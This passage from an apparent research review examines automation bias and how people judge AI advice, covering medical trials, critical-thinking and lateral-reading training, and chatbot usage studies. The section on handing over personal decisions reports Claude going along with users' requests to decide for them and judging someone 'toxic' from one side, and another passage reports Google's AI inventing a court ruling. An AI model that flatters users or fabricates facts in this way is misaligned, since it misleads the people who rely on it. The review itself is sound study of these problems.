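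Kupfer and colleagues found a similar result in their own experiment. People choosing job applicants with an AI system checked its recommendations more thoroughly if they had been told it could make errors. Telling them they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. People who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose better-suited applicants.

Trainers can also let people experience a machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) did this with a simulated industrial process, and a few other researchers have run similar studies. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, trainees who had seen the aid make mistakes later checked it more and relied on it less. This change in behaviour is a more direct result than a change in attitude, but checking does not always prevent commission errors, because some people look up the right information and still follow the wrong advice.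 The studies also used a single aid whose failures trainees could learn to expect. A chatbot can fail on almost any subject, so a few examples teach people less about where to expect errors.

### Planted errors in Lahore

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, has run three trials with doctors who had trained in using AI. In each trial, doctors worked through up to six written cases in about 75 minutes. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

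In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed the trial after 20 hours of training. Those who could consult GPT-4o as well as the usual references averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only the references. Both groups took about the same time per case. Since both had received the training, the gap shows the effect of having the model rather than the effect of the training.

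The next trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors respond to wrong advice. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

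| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on those cases, the score on the other three fell from about 85% to 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so even that drop understates the effect on doctors who read the bad advice.

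*Trust or Verify?* (2025), LUMS's registration of the trial, shows that both groups had AI advice. The trial therefore shows that doctors did worse with faulty advice than with sound advice, but not whether they would have done better with none. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, an announcement of a talk by Qazi, wrongly describes the drop as 14 points "relative to unassisted physicians". In the earlier trial, doctors without AI averaged far less than 73.3%, but we can't compare the two trials directly because the groups and conditions were different.

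All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so we cannot tell whether it prevented even larger losses or had no effect. Twenty hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating AI output, did not make doctors immune to errors in their own field. To find out whether it helped, researchers would have to give the same faulty and sound advice to doctors who had not taken the course.

### A traffic light for AI advice

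*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a way to limit the damage. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, as well as a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. This second group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

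According to LUMS's registered plan, the light's color depended on three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

A red light may have sent some doctors back to the blood tests to look for the problem, using the kind of judgment that the course had tried to teach. Others may have deferred to the three additional machines, rejecting whatever was marked red and accepting the rest without studying the case any more closely.

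Deferring to them may be reasonable. Under Lange's rule for when to trust an AI, disagreement from a comparably reliable system is one reason to think again, and the light signals such disagreement. If the light reliably picks out wrong advice, a hospital has a good reason to install it even if doctors learn nothing from it.

However, planted errors may make the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 was rating advice that people had altered to make it wrong. When ChatGPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, the same model is one of the three rating the advice, and it may be just as confident the second time. The light could then stay green. A doctor who relied on it would be in the same position as the students whose flight aid gave no warning, and training about automation bias did not reduce the students' errors in that situation.

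Qazi and colleagues tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so we can't tell which one helped. Doctors can learn from the accuracy figure how often to expect errors, while the light points to particular recommendations. The registered plan included comparing results by the light's colour, which could show whether the doctors became less careful when it was green. For now, the trial is better evidence for a safety device than for a method of teaching. A stronger test of judgment would remove the light after a few weeks and give the doctors new cases with a mixture of right and wrong advice.

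### Experience and self-knowledge

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that people read medical images much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Skitka and Mosier described these two kinds of error. The evidence includes an experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays). Sánchez treats the evidence as a warning sign rather than proof because the studies were small or had weak designs.

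Knowledge of the subject helps doctors spot false claims, but it does not always protect them. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology doctors accepted wrong advice that seemed to have a supporting citation.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

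Afterwards, students rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy had changed, for better or worse, gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy had not. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but they could not infer from this whether it had helped. A teacher who asks students to reflect on how they used a chatbot should therefore also show them the correct diagnosis.

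The students who started with the weakest rankings improved most. This is partly expected, since they had the most room to improve and people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next. The study had no group that looked at the case twice without AI, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot.

### When the AI does better alone

In trials of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with an AI have not done better than the AI by itself.

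For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors up to six cases each in late 2023, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4. Access to the model made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 scored much higher when the researchers gave it the cases directly. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model beforehand, while the doctors had to write their own, and 14 of the 50 doctors had used a language model at most once.

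Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that guided doctors through each case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested it on 70 doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system, and then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two. In the table, the scores for Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are averages.

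| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| First Lahore trial | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

The last two gaps between doctors with AI and AI alone were small enough to be due to chance. Training and a better design may have helped doctors get more from the model, but the trials differed in too many ways to be sure, and doctors still did not beat it. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites another trial, on choosing treatment, in which doctors with GPT-4 outscored those without it but took longer and again did not clearly outperform the model alone.

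The scoring favours the AI to some extent. Goh and Everett used nearly the same marking scheme, which in Everett's study had a total of 19 points per case. Twelve points are for listing findings that support or oppose three possible diagnoses, and only two are for the final diagnosis. A model can write out a complete list in seconds, whereas a busy doctor may leave out findings that seem obvious. Thoroughness may therefore explain some of the AI's advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because doctors who saw the AI's answer first also did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second.

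Everett and colleagues suspect that people find an AI's answer more persuasive if they see it before forming their own. When the AI is usually right, being persuaded raises the score. They did not plant any errors, so the trial does not show how much these doctors' scores would have fallen when the advice was wrong.

The study also found a problem with having the doctor answer first, which is otherwise a sensible habit. In a comparison of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first and 48% of the time when it had already seen the doctor's answer, even though it had been told to ignore that answer. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down a diagnosis but not show it to the chatbot until the chatbot has replied.

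### What doctors can usefully overrule

These trials are evidence against asking doctors to overrule an AI whenever they disagree with it. On written cases like these, the AI is more likely to be right. By the formula for joint accuracy, doctors who can't tell when they are right and the AI is wrong will lose more right answers than they gain by overruling it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. They were right to take the advice seriously, even though it did some harm.

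In the first Lahore trial, doctors outscored the AI in 31% of cases. LUMS quotes Qazi as saying that the AI had apparently missed warning signs and details of the patient's situation in these cases, which would give doctors a specific reason to overrule it. Still, some of the 31% must be luck, since scores vary from one attempt to the next and the weaker performer will sometimes score higher. Doctors would also have to recognise these cases at the time, without seeing the scores.

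Written cases leave out much of what doctors contribute, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and typed up the results. In a clinic, a doctor may notice that a patient is hiding how much they drink, and the AI can't take that into account unless the doctor mentions it. The trials are therefore stronger evidence about who reasons better from a fixed set of facts than about who should be in charge of a patient's care.

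Real screening programmes suggest that doctors and AI can work well together on a well-defined task. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard practice of two people reading each one. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Automation bias may well have caused some errors in this trial too, but radiologists with AI support still found more cancers overall.

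A doctor can catch some of an AI's mistakes without being better at diagnosis than the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the system wrote that a patient had a fever. One doctor pointed out that the case notes gave a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C), and the AI corrected the error. Checking each stated fact against the patient's record is a much narrower task than judging the whole diagnosis, and a doctor can do it without replacing a better opinion with their own.

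## What earlier attempts to teach good thinking achieved

Few trials have taught people to question AI answers, and most of those tested people within days or weeks of the lesson. Teachers and psychologists have been trying to improve people's thinking in general for much longer. They have taught critical thinking, ways of checking websites, forecasting, and resistance to particular biases. Each has produced gains in some trials, but it is less clear how well they carry over to new tasks. This matters for chatbots because people ask them about almost anything.

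### Critical-thinking courses

A critical-thinking course usually starts with a general principle, such as the difference between a correlation and a cause. The teacher applies it to a case, and students discuss more cases, then try some alone and get corrections. Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023) describes an experiment with over 900 twelfth-grade chemistry students. Some learned a scheme for sorting questions by type and building better ones, and practised it with their teacher. In the final test, students examined claims about topics such as a chocolate diet and came up with questions to research. The trained students did far better, but the test measured the skill they had just practised.

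In a 2015 meta-analysis, which Clearinghouse Unterricht summarises, Philip Abrami and colleagues combined the better-designed experiments on teaching good thinking from decades of research up to 2009. They included only experiments with at least three hours of lessons in total. The table gives the average advantage, in standard deviations, of students who had the lessons.

| What the tests measured | Average advantage | Number of results |
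|---|---|---|
| General critical thinking | 0.30 | 341 |
| Critical thinking within the subject taught | 0.57 | 97 |
| Willingness to think critically | 0.23 | 25 |
| Knowledge of the subject | 0.33 | 140 |

An advantage of 0.30 means the average student who had the lessons would outscore about 62% of those who didn't. The figure for thinking within a subject is less reliable, because teachers and researchers wrote many of the tests themselves. The figure is 0.40 when only standardised tests are counted.

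For general critical thinking, the advantage rose to 0.57 in the 19 results where students got more discussion, more realistic problems and more one-to-one coaching than the comparison group. Longer courses did not do significantly better than short ones. But these comparisons are between different experiments, so the courses may also have differed in other ways. Almost a quarter of the 341 results were negative, and Abrami and colleagues could not explain why. For graduate students and adults outside formal education, the average gain was not reliably above zero, which is discouraging for anyone planning a course for the general public.

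We also know little about how long the gains last. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found that students' critical thinking improves substantially during a normal college education. Colleges that tried to teach it across the whole curriculum did not necessarily achieve more in the long run.

In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), the psychologist Daniel Willingham is more pessimistic about how well these courses carry over to new problems. He notes that most evaluations use the same sort of task as the lessons. When researchers tested students on different tasks, they found either no gain or a modest one that soon faded. The average of 0.30 is consistent with this, because students taking a standardised test may face unfamiliar subjects but are still told to look for a flaw in an argument, which people reading a chatbot's reply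 are not.

### Lateral reading

*Lateral reading* means leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about whoever is behind it. Researchers at Stanford drew the method from professional fact-checkers, who judged websites much better than either historians or undergraduates did. It has four steps:

1. Stop before reading the page closely.
2. Open a new tab and search for the organisation behind the page.
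3. Scan the list of results before clicking on any, which the researchers call "click restraint".
4. Return to the original page only if the source seems worth reading.

The International Life Sciences Institute has a web address ending in .org and describes itself as a non-profit that provides science to improve health. According to *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), a few seconds of searching shows that giant food corporations back it. Someone could read the institute's entire site without learning this.

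The best evidence for teaching lateral reading comes from *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues. The study involved about 500 students at all six high schools in a city in the American Midwest. All took their usual government course, and half also practised lateral reading in six 50-minute lessons with specially trained teachers. By the end of the semester, the students who had these lessons had doubled their scores on a test of judging websites, although they still earned only half the possible points. The advantage from the lessons was 0.34 standard deviations, close to the average for critical-thinking courses. *Lateral reading* (2021) cites several earlier studies in which students from middle school to college improved after in-person lessons.

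A shorter lesson without practice did not work. Martini, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, randomly assigned 100 Italian classes to watch one of three videos, or none, before each student rated three Instagram posts about science. The videos averaged about 19 minutes. One demonstrated lateral reading on a report about polar bears, another explained common cognitive biases, and the third showed tricks used to spread false information. Among the 2,288 students, none of the videos significantly improved accuracy.

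Students were already very suspicious before seeing a video. They accepted only 32% of the valid posts and 23% of the invalid ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.27, so they could barely tell the two apart. The video about tricks made students even more suspicious. They gave lower ratings to both valid and invalid posts, so a test containing only invalid posts would have made the video look successful.

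Students who said they had used lateral reading were more accurate, but more able or interested students may have been more likely to use it. The video on the method led a few more students to try it. Martini and colleagues report that about 23% of students failed at least one attention check. The students took the test on their phones, which may have made it harder to compare several pages.

Adults have made small gains that were hard to detect later. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a trial with 2,666 people in Germany. Some learned to investigate a news outlet, while others learned to search for evidence about a claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling reliable information from unreliable, although some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, all groups had improved, including the one taught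 neither method, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between them.

### When there is no source to look up

Lateral reading starts with asking who is behind a page. A chatbot's answer may mix material from many places or come from patterns in its training text, and looking up the company that built the chatbot won't show whether the answer is right. Mike Caulfield, who developed a popular method for checking online information, calls such an answer an "information smoothie" because people can't tell where the ingredients came from. His advice for dealing with AI, as reported by Simmons University, is "Get it in, track it down, follow up."

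The user therefore has to check the claim before they have a source to check. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield suggests asking an AI first for context, then for evidence for and against the claim, and then for better sources. Once the user finds a source, they can use ordinary lateral reading to find out who is behind it. The second group in Germany was taught to search for evidence about a claim, which is closer to what chatbot users need than looking up a news outlet.

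An experiment with untrained people shows why searching may not be enough. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer on the screen. Half the answers each person saw were wrong. People could question the chatbot, click a button beside it to search the web, or consult another AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

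Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person and hardly at all on the question. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. Only 1% of the ordinary pages people visited came from links the chatbot supplied. When the chatbot was wrong, people who visited more websites or consulted other AI sources more often were not significantly more accurate.

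The choice of questions helps explain this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which search results conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. Many websites report that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal, so a quick search seems to confirm the chatbot's answer. To catch the error, a user has to notice that these websites compare kinds of animals, while the question was about one individual animal. Searching should help more on everyday questions, where most search results are right.

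The same experiment is slightly encouraging for teaching. People who said they knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right. People who trusted chatbots less were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they were less accurate when it was right. None of these people had received a lesson, so the differences may have come from something else, such as general education.

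Google now often puts its own AI answer above the search results, which complicates the method further because someone who checks a chatbot's claim there may only get another AI's answer. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* reports that when testers asked about a court ruling that did not exist, Google's AI invented a unanimous decision and a defendant. When they repeated the same history question, it gave materially different answers 43% of the time. If a user searches for a chatbot's false claim in the chatbot's own words, Google's AI could similarly invent details that support it, so it is better to search in neutral words and go on to the ordinary results.

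Links beside the AI's answer give lateral readers a starting point, but 29% of the 2,100 links Common Sense Media examined led to sites such as Reddit and Facebook, where anyone can post. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*, *The New York Times* reported that about 9% of Google's AI answers were wrong, and that more than half of the right ones linked to pages that did not fully support them. Google replied that the analysis had "serious holes". If the figures are roughly correct, then of every 1,000 answers, someone who rejected all those without full support would lose more than 455 right ones and avoid at most 90 wrong ones. A poor link is therefore a reason to look for a better source, but not to assume the answer is false.

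Teachers can already get lessons that apply lateral reading to AI. Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* has students investigate what a chatbot has told them, and Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* provides a 60-minute class. But no published trial seems to have taught people lateral reading and then measured which right and wrong AI answers they accepted.

### Forecasting and calibration

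Forecasters can learn from their mistakes more easily than most people, because they eventually find out whether they were right. In the Good Judgment Project, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues entered thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The volunteers estimated the probability of events, such as a leader losing office by a certain date, and could update their estimates as news came in.

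The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short online course on probability. It taught them to start with how often similar events had happened and then adjust for what was different this time, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases. Trained forecasters were modestly more accurate than untrained ones. This is good evidence that the training carried over within forecasting, because the questions ranged across many countries and subjects that the course had not covered, but it does not show that people reasoned better about anything else.

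The tournaments scored forecasts with the *Brier score*. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

score = (*p* − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so misplaced confidence leads to a much worse score.

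A chatbot user could practise in the same way, by writing down the probability that an answer is right before looking it up. Suppose a chatbot gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. A user who says "95%" every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.0475, but doesn't know which answers to check. A second user says "99%" for 900 answers, of which 891 are right, and "59%" for the other 100, of which 59 are right. This user is also perfectly calibrated but scores better, at 0.0331. More importantly, 41 of the chatbot's 50 errors are among the 100 answers this user doubted.

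Calibration training could therefore succeed without teaching people which answers to doubt. Learning that a chatbot is right 95% of the time would be enough to make the first user's confidence accurate.

Chatbot users also get much less feedback than forecasters do, except in a course. No published trial seems to have given people forecasting or calibration training and then tested them on AI answers.

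### Training against specific biases

Psychologists long doubted that training could do much to reduce biases, partly because people who know about a bias still tend to think it affects others more than themselves. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported better results from a single training session. Some participants watched a video explaining several biases and how to counter them. Others played a computer game in which they made decisions, learned how biased they had been, and practised again.

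One of the biases was *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Both the video and the game reduced bias, and much of the improvement remained at a later follow-up. The game, which gave people practice and personal feedback, generally worked better. People also improved on kinds of problem the training had not covered. But the follow-up consisted of test questions about bias, which may have reminded people of what they had learned.

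In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues trained graduate students to resist confirmation bias and tested them without that reminder, by hiding the test in a business case from the students' own courses. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after launching in unusually cold weather. Because of the timetable, some students trained before the case and others after it. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the inferior option that the case seemed to favour.

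This is some of the best evidence that a short lesson can change decisions when nobody mentions bias. But the students were working on a classroom exercise, and they were not randomly assigned, since the timetable decided who trained first. By contrast, the Italian video about biases, also a single lesson, had almost no effect on how well students judged Instagram posts. Those students could not practise on their own decisions, and knowing about confirmation bias may be little help to someone who can't tell whether a claim about DNA is plausible.

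No published trial appears to have given people general training against biases and then tested how they handled right and wrong answers from a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from training about automation bias and chatbot sycophancy, which helped only partly.

### Why people don't use what they have learned

Psychologists call using a skill on a new kind of task *transfer*. People often fail to transfer a skill because they don't notice that a new problem calls for it. In his American Educator article, Willingham describes an experiment that asked participants how doctors could destroy a tumour with a ray without damaging healthy tissue. Some participants had just read a story about rebels attacking a fortress, which contained an equivalent problem and its solution, but they still could not solve the medical problem. When the researchers mentioned that the story might help, almost everyone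 solved it.

People could easily fail in a similar way with a chatbot, by forgetting to apply a principle they already understand. Most people know that two throws won't show whether a die is loaded, but they may decide that a chatbot is reliable after it gets two answers right. A chatbot that is wrong one time in five will still get two in a row right 64% of the time.

Practice on many different problems makes people more likely to recognise when a principle applies. Comparing examples can speed this up. Business students who compared two stories with the same solution, one about international shipping and one about a student holiday, were more likely to use that solution two weeks later than students who had only read the stories. Labelling each step in a method with its purpose also helps people adapt the step when the problem changes. Willingham recommends at least three to five years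 of practice for skills that should last, far more than any of the trials with AI included.

People may also recognise what kind of problem they face and still lack the knowledge to solve it. Anyone can learn that a fair experiment compares similar groups, but only someone who knows the subject can say which similarities matter. Philosophers of education have long argued about whether it makes sense to teach critical thinking as a separate subject. John McPeck held that it doesn't, because thinking is always about something. Others, such as Robert Ennis and Harvey Siegel, replied that some errors of reasoning are the same in every field, and that people can learn to spot them.

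Willingham reports in *How to teach critical thinking* that scientists agree knowledge of the subject is crucial, but disagree about whether good thinkers have a few general skills or many specific ones. He advises schools to teach the specific ones, because there is little theory on how to teach general skills. Experts lose much of their advantage outside their own field. Neurologists, for example, do not diagnose heart conditions well, despite years of practice in diagnosis.

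Research on forecasting and lateral reading provides the strongest evidence that judgment is not only a by-product of knowing a subject. The forecasters improved on questions about many countries after a short course that taught them nothing about those countries. Fact-checkers with a few general habits were much better at judging websites than historians, even though historians know how to evaluate documents. These habits worked because they led people to information they lacked. A fact-checker who knows nothing about nutrition can still find out who funds a nutrition institute and read experts' explanations of what is wrong with its claims.

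A general habit can therefore make up for some missing knowledge when good sources are available. If the club treasurer knows little about tax, she can still look for the tax office's own page and check that it covers clubs like hers. But if she misunderstands a legal term on the page, she may read carefully and still accept the chatbot's wrong answer.

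## Records of real use, and what people say about themselves

People in an experiment usually know someone is studying them, and they work on problems the researchers chose. At home or at work, nobody reminds them to be careful. To find out what people do there, researchers study records of real conversations and work, or survey people.

### Students who ignored good advice

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, analysed 315 conversations that 182 students at a private American university had with GPT-4 in autumn 2023. The students were taking introductory courses in subjects such as physics and economics, and normally practised in groups led by trained fellow students. For the first 30 minutes of some sessions, ChatGPT replaced those leaders while the students took a short quiz. The students chose whether to ask it about a question, and nobody planted errors in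 its replies.

The researchers sorted each conversation by whether ChatGPT was factually right, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed its advice, and whether the student's final answer was right. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues' measures, this scheme doesn't require the student to have an answer before getting advice, and a student who is still learning the subject may not have one.

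| ChatGPT's reply | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Right but not relevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not rely on ChatGPT too much. In 46 conversations a student ignored good advice and got the question wrong, while in only 13 a student followed wrong advice and got it wrong. But ChatGPT gave far more right advice than wrong, so students had many more chances to ignore right advice than to follow wrong advice. Students ignored 81 of the 212 right and relevant replies (38%) and followed 30 of the 56 wrong ones (54%), so the result is reversed when measured as proportions. They followed right advice 62% of the time, only 8 points more often than wrong advice,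 a gap that could easily be chance.

Even these proportions are uncertain. GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and the researchers checked it against people's labels on fewer than 30 conversations, where the two agreed more than 85% of the time. Only 18% of the replies counted as wrong, so a fairly small number of mislabelled conversations could change that group a lot. Students who followed "wrong" advice also got the question right 57% of the time, versus 50% for those who followed right advice. One likely reason is that GPT-4o judged each reply against the student's message, not the quiz question, so a reply could be labelled wrong because of an error on a side issue.

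It is hard to tell from a transcript whether someone followed advice. One student asked ChatGPT for the formula relating heat to entropy, and it correctly replied that you divide the heat by the temperature. The student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvin. The paper uses this as an example of a student who followed good advice and failed, but then explains that the student did not follow the advice.

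The students were much less willing to follow ChatGPT than the participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, who accepted about 93% of the right answers they asked for and 80% of the wrong ones. The laboratory chatbot gave complete answers that people could copy, while the students mostly asked about a concept or a procedure and then had to apply the reply themselves. The students also had little experience with ChatGPT in 2023 and were used to human help, and some had slow connections. Almost half consulted it on only one question. These students relied on ChatGPT too little, but students who have since used chatbots for three years may behave quite differently.

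### When the answer looks finished

Companies that run chatbots have far larger records. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Anthropic used a language model to look for 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled use, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

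In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude made a finished product, such as a document, a piece of code or a small app. People gave more instructions in these conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide an example. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to visibly check a fact and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

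A polished product may make people assume the work is done. This would fit the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it. But Anthropic points out that people may test a product outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Some products also contain few facts to check. Someone designing a website button has less reason to question Claude's reasoning than someone asking for a legal analysis.

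The company also found that people built on earlier replies in 85.7% of the conversations, and that they were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in those conversations as in the rest. It advises users to "stay in the conversation". However, a longer conversation gives people more chances to question something, and questioning a reply is itself a way of building on it. The figure therefore can't show that sending more messages makes people more critical.

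### Handing over personal decisions

Researchers can seldom mark answers to questions about relationships or values as right or wrong. For these questions, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones in which people might be giving up their own judgment. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

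The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or signs that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, asking Claude "should I send this now?" is a mild sign that someone is letting it decide their actions, and having it make many decisions in different parts of life is a severe one.

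One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| What could happen to the user | Mild signs | Moderate signs | Severe signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that are not their own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
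| Actions that don't fit their values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe signs of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those on health and wellness and under 1% of those on software. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, and Claude told them the exact words and emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending the message. Others asked whether someone they knew was "toxic", and Claude gave a firm verdict after hearing only one side of a quarrel.

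Claude rarely pushed people into giving up their own judgment. According to Anthropic, people asked Claude for decisions and usually accepted them with little resistance, and Claude went along instead of asking what mattered to them. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe signs of this pattern got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had written, and some of these people wrote things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations well. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a conversation helped them, especially before they have acted on it.

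Not every one of these conversations is a failure of judgment, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring is not harmful in itself. A person who struggles to write in a second language may know exactly what they want to tell their sister and only need the words. The researchers found signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the person's values in 0.018%. They think these counts of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never return to the chat to say so.

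In both studies, Anthropic used its own models to examine its own product. It has a commercial interest in finding that harm is rare, although it also published the awkward result about ratings. Claude may also overlook faults it shares with the version it is judging. For example, it may not flag a flattering reply that it finds reasonable. The researchers compared Claude's ratings with people's, and over 95% were within one level on the four-level scale. But this test is lenient, because a rater that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all except the severe ones.

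Outsiders can't simply repeat the analysis, because the conversations are private. In a pilot programme, Anthropic ran analyses for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The programme let outside researchers choose some of the questions, but Anthropic still paid for the runs, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed them.

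### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medical records can also help show whether experienced people lose a skill when they use AI regularly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

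Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

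Doctors who get used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less carefully when there isn't one. But nobody assigned doctors at random to work with AI, and other things changed at the same time:

- **The patients.** Those in the second period were slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common after 60. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so they could not fully adjust for who was being examined.
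- **The workload.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Including those done with AI, examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking.
- **Chance.** The largest fall was at the centre that had started with the highest rate, 39.7%. Part of that fall may simply be a return to normal.

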